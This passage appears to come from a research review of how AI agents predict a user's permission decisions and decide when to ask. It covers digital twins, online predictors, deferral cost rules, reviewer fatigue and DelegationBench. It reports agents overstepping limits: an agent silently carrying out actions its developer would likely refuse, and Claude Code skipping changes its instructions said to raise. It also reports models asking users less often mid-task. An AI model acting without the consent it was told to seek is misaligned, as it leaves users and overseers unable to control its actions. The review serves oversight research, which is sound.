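A person who prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40 has *v*(30) > 0.8 *v*(40). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 *v*(30) > 0.2 *v*(40), so the same person should prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40. Many people instead choose the 20% chance of $40. Ellis and Huang tested for this and related reversals, up to four per person. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of the agent with instructions by 4.1 percentage points and that of the agent with choices by 2.6. Among people with no reversals, neither agent was significantly more accurate than the other.

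The agent with choices did better for 46% of participants and the agent with instructions for 28%. When participants had to pick one, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

The three-point advantage for choices may not carry over to permissions. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, so past choices were bound to be relevant. A month of approved train tickets is little evidence of what Ruth would permit with her bank records, but a sentence from her about them would settle the matter. Her instructions, rather than her past clicks, also set the limits of what she has authorised.

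Ellis and Huang also gave agents both a person's instructions and their choices, and looked at the cases where the two conflicted. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. Ruth would presumably want "never open my bank records" to hold every time, which is a good reason not to leave such conflicts to a language model.

### Learning after every decision

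*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent of the same name that adjusts how often it checks with the developer. It handles the developer's written instructions separately from their past approvals and refusals. Ordinary software enforces strict rules, such as never changing files in a certain folder, before any prediction is made. Looser guidance goes into the language model's prompt when it is relevant. The approvals and refusals train a separate predictor, and its scores are never passed to the language model.

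This predictor uses logistic regression, one of the simplest methods for estimating the chance of a yes. It describes each proposed action by 13 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₁₃. They include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it involves security, how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes, and how confident the language model is. The predictor multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score *p* between 0 and 1:

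*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃)))

The method is "online", which means that the weights change after every decision. Let *y* be 1 if the developer approves and 0 if not. In the standard form of the update, each weight *wᵢ* changes by

η(*y* − *p*)*xᵢ*,

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the developer refuses an action that scored 0.95, the weights move 19 times as far as they would after the refusal of a similar action that scored 0.05. Confident mistakes therefore teach the predictor the most, as long as the developer gets to see them. The weights start from the designers' guesses, so Hedwig has a working predictor before the developer has decided anything.

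The score determines how Hedwig handles an action. In Shukla and colleagues' demonstration, Hedwig silently approved actions that scored above 0.90, approved those between 0.20 and 0.90 but flagged them for the developer to look at afterwards, and stopped to ask only below 0.20. The middle band is very permissive. If the score is a fair estimate of the chance of approval, the developer would probably refuse an action that scores 0.30, but Hedwig carries it out anyway. That may be tolerable for code, which a developer can usually restore, but Ruth can't unsend an email. Sensible cut-offs depend on how bad a wrong approval is compared with an interruption.

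Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two invented developers and have not yet tested it with real ones. The cautious developer refused all changes to public interfaces, data models and configuration, while the permissive one approved 19 changes out of 20. They trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions from each and gave it two small programming tasks, with 11 write operations in all. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which of the 11 each developer would have wanted to review. It picked four for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one.

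Hedwig asked the cautious developer about six operations, including all four that the judge had picked. It asked the permissive developer about four, all unnecessarily. For comparison, the team gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Claude Code never asked the permissive developer about anything, but it asked the cautious one about only two of the judge's four operations and skipped two changes that its instructions had told it to raise. Each system did the tasks once per developer, so the evidence that Hedwig is better at catching what matters comes from only two operations.

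One of the learned weights also moved in an unexpected direction. By the paper's account of its signs, the weight on risky types of change moved slightly towards approval for the cautious developer, whose refusals would be expected to push it the other way, and against approval for the permissive developer. The designers' starting guesses may already have been too strict, or the weight on earlier refusals may have absorbed the effect. The 15 decisions behind these particular figures may also have been too few to determine 13 weights.

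### Turning one decision into a rule

A faster way to cut down on prompts is to turn a single answer into a general rule. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing ways of involving users in an agent's permissions, and according to Yan, one of its assistants makes rules this way. The paper tests six assistants in three scenarios, with three simulated users answering the prompts. User input could make the agent considerably safer, but the results also depended on realistic user behaviour such as fatigue, and no design was best everywhere. Yan infers from the evaluation that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

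This is hard to avoid, because a single decision is compatible with many rules. Suppose Ruth lets her assistant forward the plans for a family reunion to her cousin Dan. That approval fits three rules she might be happy with, which are to send Dan anything about the reunion, to send the plans to any relative, or to send them to anyone who writes in and claims to be a relative. Under the last rule, the assistant would send a stranger the address and the date. Brigham and colleagues use a similar case, in which someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion and perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative.

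Even a rule of the right breadth can go out of date. Ruth may have said yes because Dan was helping to organise the reunion, and the rule would still apply after she and Dan had fallen out. Matt Robb's "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages went wrong in a similar way.

A very narrow rule avoids these mistakes but saves few prompts. Yan mentions a system that compromises by reusing an approval only within set limits on the tool and the details of the request. For Ruth, this could mean reusing an approval only for the same recipient and the same event.

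It also helps if people can see and undo what the system has inferred from their answers. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 permission systems they surveyed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others updated their rules from users' decisions and gave users no way to prevent or reverse the update. Hedwig gives developers more control. When a developer writes a rule, Hedwig shows how it interprets the rule and asks the developer to confirm before saving it. The developer can later withdraw trust for one kind of change without erasing everything else Hedwig has learned. An assistant that did the same with inferred rules could show Ruth the rule "forward reunion plans to anyone who says they are family", and she could change "anyone who says they are family" to "Dan" before the next email arrived.

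## How accurately models predict an individual's answers

Most of the evidence on how well a model can predict a particular person comes from digital twins, because researchers have far more survey answers than records of people approving or rejecting an agent's actions. Accuracy figures for twins mean little without something to compare them with, and the same is true of the 85.1% that Wu and colleagues reported for data permissions.

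### Reading a score

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for testing digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which took each person almost two and a half hours. They held back each person's answers to 88 of the questions, which came from classic experiments on biased judgement and a survey about prices, and had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, predict them from the person's other answers. The same people answered the 88 questions again a few weeks after they first answered them.

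On a yes-or-no question, a prediction scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a numerical scale, it earns partial credit:

score = 1 − (distance between the predicted and actual answers) / (length of the scale)

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin predicts 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

| Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 59.17% |
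| Digital twins | 71.72% |
| The same people, a few weeks later | 81.72% |

The last row is the test-retest agreement, which measures how closely people match their own earlier answers. Dividing 71.72 by 81.72 gives about 88%, so one could say that the twins are 88% as accurate as the people themselves. It is reasonable to allow for people's inconsistency, but the ratio is flattering. By the same arithmetic, random choice is 72% as accurate as the people themselves. A more informative calculation asks how far the twins get from random choice towards the retest score:

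(71.72 − 59.17) / (81.72 − 59.17) = 56%.

Test-retest agreement is a useful benchmark for a model's accuracy but not a strict limit, although researchers often treat it as one on the grounds that nobody can predict a person better than that person can. To see how a model can exceed it, suppose Ruth would allow a certain kind of request nine times out of ten, depending on her mood. Any two of her answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a model that always predicts "allow" is right 90% of the time. Retest agreement is lower because her mood can affect both of the answers being compared, whereas it can't affect the model's prediction.

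### The typical person is hard to beat

Random choice is a weak baseline. A stronger one ignores the individual and predicts the average of other people's answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared this baseline with a language model on four public datasets, and the average outperformed the model on all of them. In the paper's reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 test, the twins scored 72.65% and the average answer scored 75.56%. That makes the twins 89% as accurate as the people themselves, and the average answer 93%.

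The scoring explains part of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 4 is never more than three points from the actual answer, so it never scores below 50%. The average also uses other people's answers to the question being predicted, which the twins did not have. A company with many users would have these answers for common requests, such as reading a calendar, but not for unusual ones.

Few researchers have checked their models against this baseline. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used simulated answers. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer would have done.

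Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the same twins much more broadly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 panel back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation, and asked the twins the same questions. The studies had 164 outcomes. Accuracy again uses partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
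|---|---|---|
| Answers to all 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference between 0.748 and 0.746 is not statistically significant. A model given hundreds of a person's answers about their personality, reasoning and spending was no more accurate than one given fourteen facts such as age, income and political party. A model given no information about the person was only slightly less accurate.

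The full record did improve correlation, which Peng and colleagues calculated separately for each outcome. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. In their example, two people of similar background rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both people, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the full-record twins put the two people in the right order. A permission predictor might likewise rank Ruth correctly as stricter than her sister and still mispredict what each of them would allow. The twins' ordering was also weak, since a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

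Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
- **Stereotyping.** The answers of twins with the full record were closer still to those of twins with only demographic facts.
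- **Uneven representation.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins were more trusting than people, of both technology and other people. For example, they thought online targeting intruded less on their privacy and were more willing to accept hiring by algorithm.
- **Excessive rationality.** Twins knew facts that people did not, and made fewer of the usual errors of judgement.

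The original Twin-2K-500 test has an example of the last distortion. The test described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did.

Better use of the same data might not have helped much. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the full records of up to 650 participants and their answers to each new question, then tested it on other participants. The correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the records, though unusually detailed, contained limited information about what people would say on the new subjects.

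### Why interviews seem to work better

In the best-known positive result, reported in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, twins based on interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) updates that work, and its November 2026 version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The model used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The team removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

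| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Adding demographic facts again made predictions almost no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. But the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the retest score. This is good evidence that a model can learn something about an individual that the most common answer does not capture.

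Park and colleagues' 72.8% is a much better result than Peng and colleagues' 0.748, even though the number is slightly lower. Random choice scored 35% in Park and colleagues' study, which counted only exact matches, but 63% in Peng and colleagues' study, which gave partial credit.

The questions also differed in how closely they related to the information collected about each person. A two-hour interview about work, family, religion and politics reveals a lot that bears on a survey of social attitudes. A personality test and a few economic games reveal less about whether someone would share a particular news story. Ahn and colleagues found a similar difference within Twin-2K-500, where the twins captured far more of what was distinctive about a person on ten questions about government policy than on 29 others.

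Correlations are even easier to misread, because researchers can calculate them across people for a single question, as Peng and colleagues did, or across questions for a single person, as Park and colleagues did in the first version of their study. The second method usually gives a much higher number. Nearly everyone would let an assistant open a calendar and nearly no one would let it post their passwords online, so predictions based only on this would correlate well with Ruth's answers across requests, and equally well with her neighbour's.

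In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated correlations across people and across questions for Twin-2K-500, using several other models. The correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 and were no better than chance for about half of the tasks. The correlations across questions ranged from medium to large.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports better results using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households for decades. The study built twins of 500 participants and tested them on 183 questions left out of the twins' data. The best accuracy, with partial credit, was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, three times what Peng and colleagues found. The results were probably better because the missing questions came from the same survey as the rest, so the twins'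 data often contained closely related answers. For example, a model can predict many answers about work from the fact that someone has retired. Extra data brought diminishing returns once a twin had the more informative three-quarters of the available questions.

### What twins miss about a person

Ahn and colleagues worked out which part of a person's answers the twins fail to predict. They treat each answer as a sum:

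answer = average answer to the question + the person's general leaning + the person's leaning on this question + noise

Suppose Ruth's general leaning is to be slightly stricter about data than most people. She also has leanings on particular questions, such as being relaxed about her calendar and very strict about her bank account. The noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as her mood.

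Because the Twin-2K-500 participants answered the same questions twice, Ahn and colleagues could estimate what made up the variation around the average answers. Leanings on particular questions accounted for 54.8%, general leanings for 6.4%, and noise for 38.8%. The twins recovered about a third of the general leanings but only a tenth of the question-specific part. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the question-specific part, so that part was largely predictable, but not from the description given to the twins.

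This explains why accuracy is respectable but correlation is weak. The twins do well by predicting the average answer, adjust it a little for the kind of person, and miss most of what is particular to the individual.

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the task, did not solve the problem. In Peng and colleagues' studies, a model fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers gave answers that varied almost as much as people's did, but it recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as it had before fine-tuning.

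A low average error can hide this failure, as *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the study, language models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and tried to answer a 60-question personality test as each person would. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But its error was only 0.2 for the most open quarter of the group and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. The group was very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a high guess was usually close. Two smaller models that saw no posts did slightly better than GPT-4, with an average error of 0.47.

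Di Cursi and colleagues tested only older models, so their figures are weak evidence of what current ones can do. But a permission predictor could fail in the same way. Its average accuracy could look fine even if it predicted poorly for the most cautious users, who have the most to lose from a wrong approval.

### Newer models have helped only a little

Zhang and Ma tested several models on Twin-2K-500, including some from 2026, such as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, no real improvement on the 71.72% that GPT-4.1 mini scored in 2025. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 experimental effects seen in people, while the other models reproduced between five and seven. It was therefore better at imitating how people behave on average, but not clearly better at imitating individuals. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis of Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-5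 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted individual differences slightly less well than the older GPT-4.1.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in September in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, which asked whether researchers could survey fewer people if they used digital twins. Newer models and richer personal data improved some scores but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed. They point out that randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the people in a study would leave every average unchanged, so matching the averages does not show that the twins predict individuals' answers.

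The reverse can also happen, and it is more useful for oversight. A predictor may consistently overestimate how much people will allow but rank their willingness correctly. Some real answers, such as those from Christiano's random checks, would reveal the error, and the designer could correct it by raising the threshold for approval. This kind of correction cannot make up for a predictor's lack of knowledge about Ruth.

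Park and colleagues' result with Claude Opus 5.5 is the most encouraging one from a late-2026 model, but the model may explain little of it. With the interview alone, accuracy was 87% of the retest score, compared with the 85% reported in 2024, though the two figures may not be based on exactly the same questions. Adding survey answers to the interview raised the ratio to 92%. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better still when the team fine-tuned it on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, matching 75.2% of answers. Fine-tuned on demographic facts instead, it matched only 62.2%. On this evidence, a developer would gain more from better data about Ruth, and from other people's answers to the same questions, than from a larger model.

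### Predicting privacy decisions

Privacy surveys are closer to what an agent's overseer has to predict, and here the results vary widely. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) drew 1,000 people from five published studies of how people share data with chatbots and other AI systems. They gave nine language models a description of each person and had them predict 9,400 answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time with the description and 36.3% without it. Predicting the most common answer to each question would have been right 48.8% of the time, although that baseline used the participants' own answers, which the models did not have.

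The descriptions covered people's experience with AI, their stated attitudes to privacy and, in three of the studies, their demographics. Attitudes and experience together worked best. For many of the models, attitudes were less useful than experience, which Flemings and Annavaram attribute to the "privacy paradox", a well-known gap between how much people say they care about privacy and what they share.

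A larger model or more reasoning time made little difference to accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored 39.3% and its smaller version 38.0%, and giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Prompts based on established theories of privacy did not help either.

These scores are far below the 85.1% that Wu and colleagues reported. They are also below the best result in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), where a system called Narriva correctly predicted up to 87% of people's data-sharing decisions in one dataset. Narriva uses a language model to turn a person's past privacy answers into a short written profile. It then tests the profile against answers already on record and revises it until the profile predicts them consistently.

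Much of the gap comes from scoring. Most of the PrivacySim questions offered four or five answers, such as "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "usually", and only an exact match counted. Wu and colleagues' predictor chose only between allowing and refusing, in cases where people had a settled view. When Flemings and Annavaram also accepted a neighbouring answer on the five-point scales, Gemini's score rose to 62.7%. It scored 62.3% without any description of the person, so the looser rule removed nearly all the benefit of describing them.

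A fairer comparison is how much the personal information added to accuracy. In PrivacySim, it added about four percentage points to Gemini's accuracy. The profiles that Fawaz and colleagues built added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the dataset. The main difference is that PrivacySim deliberately gave the models no past decisions. A record of what someone has already shared, and with whom, is much better evidence of whether they would tell a chatbot about their health than their statement that they worry about privacy.

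### From survey answers to an agent's actions

Survey results probably understate how well a predictor can do on routine work. Twin researchers keep the answer to the target question out of the model's data, but an assistant faces many of the same decisions repeatedly. If Ruth has already approved or rejected forty invoices, the forty-first is more like a repeated survey question than a new one, and Ahn and colleagues found that an earlier answer to the same question was several times as useful as a twin. The survey results are a better guide to the first request of a new kind, such as the first time the assistant asks to open her bank records.

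These results may even overstate how accurately models predict decisions with real consequences. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for money. Twins built from demographic facts had an average error of 0.27. Using interviews and surveys did not reduce the error (0.29), even though people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 0.21. Interviews and surveys therefore helped to predict people's opinions but not their choices in these games. Five games are a narrow test, but approving a payment is more like playing one of them than like stating an opinion.

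A survey question also contains most of what the respondent needs to know, but an agent's request may leave out important facts, as Muse's did when it sent a buyer to Matt Robb's home.

The tendency to predict the typical person also makes permission predictors harder to test. Suppose that almost anyone would allow 380 of the assistant's 400 daily actions, and that people are evenly divided over the other 20. A predictor that knew nothing about Ruth could approve everything and be right about 390 times, or 97.5% of the time. All of its errors would be on the contested actions, where a prediction specific to her would be most useful. Developers should therefore report accuracy on contested actions separately, and compare it with the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer rather than with chance.

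For an overseer, it also matters whether a wrong prediction is too permissive or too strict, but a survey score treats both the same. The twins' trusting attitude to technology suggests that they might approve too much. In PrivacySim, people with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models associated this experience with willingness to share data, when some of these people were more guarded. If so, a predictor built this way would also be too permissive with some of the people most likely to use an agent. But Wu and colleagues' predictor was too strict about payment details, so a developer would have to measure both kinds of error for each kind of action.

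## When to ask instead of relying on the prediction

A system that uses a predictor with a known error rate still needs a rule for deferral, which means passing a decision to the person instead of acting on the predicted answer. The simplest rule is to defer when the expected harm from a mistake is greater than the burden of asking the person.

### Weighing a mistake against a question

Let *p* be the probability that Ruth would approve an action, *L* the loss if the assistant does something she didn't want, and *c* the cost of asking her. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. If Ruth always answers correctly, asking costs only *c*. The assistant should therefore ask when

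(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

Each approval in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds, so a question costs Ruth $0.10 if she values her time at $45 an hour. If *p* is 94.4%, the accuracy that Wu and colleagues' combined model reached when it was confident, acting without asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost less than about $1.79 ($0.10 divided by 0.056). Misfiling an invoice might cost less than that, but few mistaken payments would. For an email that could lose Ruth $2,000 of business, *p* would have to exceed 99.995%. Confirming that a predictor was that reliable would take tens of thousands of her answers, so in practice the assistant should always ask about such emails.

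*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a version of this rule in a program called LookOut. The program read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

Doing nothing can also be a mistake, because Ruth may have wanted the action. If a wanted action is worth *B* to her, she loses *pB* on average when the assistant doesn't take it. If the choice is between acting and doing nothing, the assistant should act only when *p* exceeds *L*/(*L* + *B*). For a payment that is worth $5 to her if she wants it and costs her $200 if she doesn't, that threshold is 97.6%.

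The assistant can also do less than it had planned. When LookOut could not work out which day an email referred to, it showed the user the whole week. Ruth's assistant could save a reply as a draft instead of sending it, which would make *L* so small that the assistant would rarely need to ask.

An action with a low expected loss can still carry a small chance of a large loss. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10,000 has an expected loss of only $1. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for the agent to proceed: the expected loss must be below both a fixed limit and the expected loss from abstaining, and the probability of a loss above that limit must be small enough.

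The burden of asking varies too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides it into a penalty for taking the person's attention and another for every period the agent spends waiting. The agent can also search for the answer itself, as Ruth's assistant might check her calendar before asking whether she is free. If the attention penalty is small, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits, but if it is large, the agent should search for longer first. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds extra penalties for questions that demand more of the user and for those whose answers are unlikely to help, because a simple count would treat every question alike.

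### When the person isn't paying attention

So far Ruth has caught every unwanted action when asked. Suppose instead that she catches only a fraction *h* of them and approves the rest. Asking now costs *c* plus the expected loss from the unwanted actions she lets through, (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*L*. It is better than acting unasked when

(1 − *p*)*hL* > *c*.

With *p* still at 94.4% and a question still costing $0.10, the break-even point rises quickly as her attention falls.

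| Share of unwanted actions Ruth catches | Asking beats acting when a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.79 |
| 54%, as in Yan's experiment | $3.31 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | $13.13 |
| 5%, as late in Anthropic's sessions | $35.71 |

The assistant should not act more freely when Ruth is tired. Take the payment that is worth $5 if she wants it and costs $200 if she doesn't. The expected cost is $11.20 if the assistant pays without asking and $4.72 if it does nothing. If it asks, the expected cost is $0.10 when she is fully attentive but $9.78 when she catches only 13.6% of unwanted actions. Asking is better than doing nothing only if she catches at least 59% of them, so when she is tired, she is better off if the assistant holds the payment until she has time to read the request properly.

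Her attention also depends on how often the assistant asks. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, most deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. The best share to send was between 64% and 72% for all three capacities Turan tried.

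Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers. But if people tire in anything like this way, the decision to ask a question should account for the attention it takes from later ones. Microsoft similarly argued, in a response to a US government consultation, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites this response.

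### Why the probabilities have to be right

The rule needs a well-calibrated predictor, one whose predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose a predictor is 99% sure that Ruth would approve a purchase, and a mistake would cost her $5. The expected loss is $0.05, so the assistant buys without asking. If she would actually refuse one in ten such purchases, the expected loss is $0.50, five times the cost of a question.

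A predictor can be well calibrated on average and still be a poor guide to when to ask. It could underestimate how often Ruth approves calendar actions and overestimate how often she approves payments, with the two errors cancelling out. It could also give every action the same probability, equal to Ruth's overall approval rate. That predictor would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help choose which actions to ask about.

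Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, tested a confidence threshold. They built digital twins of 88 paid survey-takers from each person's answers to 25 background questions and three practice surveys. OpenAI's GPT-4o then predicted each person's answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen number. The twin answered for the person when confidence was above 75% and deferred otherwise.

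| Questions | Share | Average confidence | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by the twin | 51.1% | 88.8% | 0.97 |
| Deferred to the person | 48.9% | 51.0% | 1.47 |
| All | 100% | 70.4% | 1.22 |

The twins' confidence was informative, since they made larger errors on the questions they deferred. But at 88.8%, it was too high to be the probability of an exact match. If 88.8% of their answers had been exactly right and the rest had been off by the maximum of six points, the average error would have been 0.67, and the actual average was higher. A designer who used 88.8% as the probability in the cost rule would ask too rarely.

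With a fixed threshold, every mistake also counts as equally costly. Even with perfect calibration, 75% is the right threshold only when a mistake costs four times as much as a question. For Ruth, that means a mistake that costs $0.40. Christiano's random checks might show that predictions scored at 99% are right only 90% of the time, and the software could correct for that, but the threshold should still depend on how much a mistake would cost for each action.

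### Asking when models of the person disagree

Christiano suggested another approach, which is to ask the person when several plausible models of them disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that one version of this approach needs to ask less and less often.

1. The system starts with a list of possible models of Ruth, each with a weight for how plausible it is. When she answers a question, the models that gave her answer a higher probability gain weight.
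2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those above it.
3. For each possible decision, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it.
4. It makes each decision with that lowest probability, and asks Ruth with whatever probability is left over.

Suppose two models remain. One gives a 90% chance that Ruth would approve an email and the other gives 60%. Across the two models, the lowest probability is 60% for approving and 10% for refusing, so the system allows the email 60% of the time, blocks it 10% of the time and asks her the other 30%.

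If both models gave 60%, the system would never ask. It would allow the email 60% of the time and block it 40% of the time, copying Ruth's own inconsistency. That suits Cohen and colleagues' aim of imitating a person faithfully, but it is an odd way to handle permissions, because Ruth would presumably rather be asked than have the decision made at random. Disagreement between the models therefore works better as an additional reason to ask than as a replacement for the cost rule.

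The main theorem limits how often the system asks. Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step *t*, *A* the number of possible decisions, and *w* the initial weight of the true model of Ruth. Then

expected value of (θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …) ≤ *A*(24/*w* + 12)/α³.

Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must fall towards zero, though the system may never stop asking altogether. A second theorem shows that the system has a probability of at least 1 − α/*w* of keeping the true model throughout. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if a disaster would be very unlikely with the person making every decision, it stays unlikely when the system takes over, although their limit on its probability is looser.

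The limit on questions is far too high to be useful in practice. With two possible decisions, a starting weight of 1% for the true model and α at 0.01%, the true model has at least a 99% chance of staying under consideration, but the limit would allow the assistant to ask about all four hundred of Ruth's daily actions for 33 billion years.

A small simulation went much better. A system with about half a million candidate models learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the human expert about 487 times on average. Only about 12,300 of those steps involved a client, so it asked on about 4% of the real decisions. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

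The theorems and the simulation assume that one of the models matches the real person exactly. Ruth doesn't have to be consistent, or even stay the same, as long as one of the models describes how she changes. But Cohen and colleagues accept that no computer model will ever do this, and they leave open what happens when the best model is only close. If every model shared the digital twins' excessive trust in technology, they would all agree to some things that Ruth would refuse.

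### How well language models choose when to ask

In many agents, the language model that does the work also decides when to ask the user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how well ten models make this decision. Each of its 156 scenarios has an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the agent proposes moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days. In a matching scenario, the agent proposes deleting the same image permanently.

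The scenarios include 48 such matched pairs, each varying one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result. In the cost rule, the user's request mainly affects *p*, while the stakes and reversibility affect *L*. A model that asks at the right times should respond to all three.

Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149. The models matched the majority label 50.6% to 73.4% of the time. For comparison, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule after looking at the scenarios. Under this rule, the agent asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule matched the majority label 69.1% of the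 time, more often than eight of the ten models.

Yet the keyword rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models shifted in the expected direction in 22 to 34 of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that matched the students most often, didn't respond to the stakes in any of the 12 pairs that varied them. A model can therefore score high while ignoring *L*.

The models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the user hadn't, every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points. The students' votes for acting fell less, from 80.6% to 52.8%. Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by between 17 and 63 points, but 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else, so those results are less certain.

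The way a scenario was presented also affected how often models acted. Pochampally presented 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, for example with the options in a different order or with no options at all. Between formats, the rate of acting varied by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, the most consistent model, and by up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, the least consistent. A threshold tuned for one format could therefore be badly wrong for another.

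Pochampally also turned the same 48 scenarios into tasks that the models had to do themselves with simulated tools. The models could always ask the user a question, but all ten, including the five shown here, asked less often than when they judged a proposed action.

| Model | Asked permission when judging | Asked the user when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
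| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

When acting, the models did not see the proposed action, had to construct their own, and saw no mention of permission. Any of these differences between the two tests could explain the drop. Even so, the result favours holding each action while a separate component judges it, rather than trusting an agent to stop and ask in the middle of a task.

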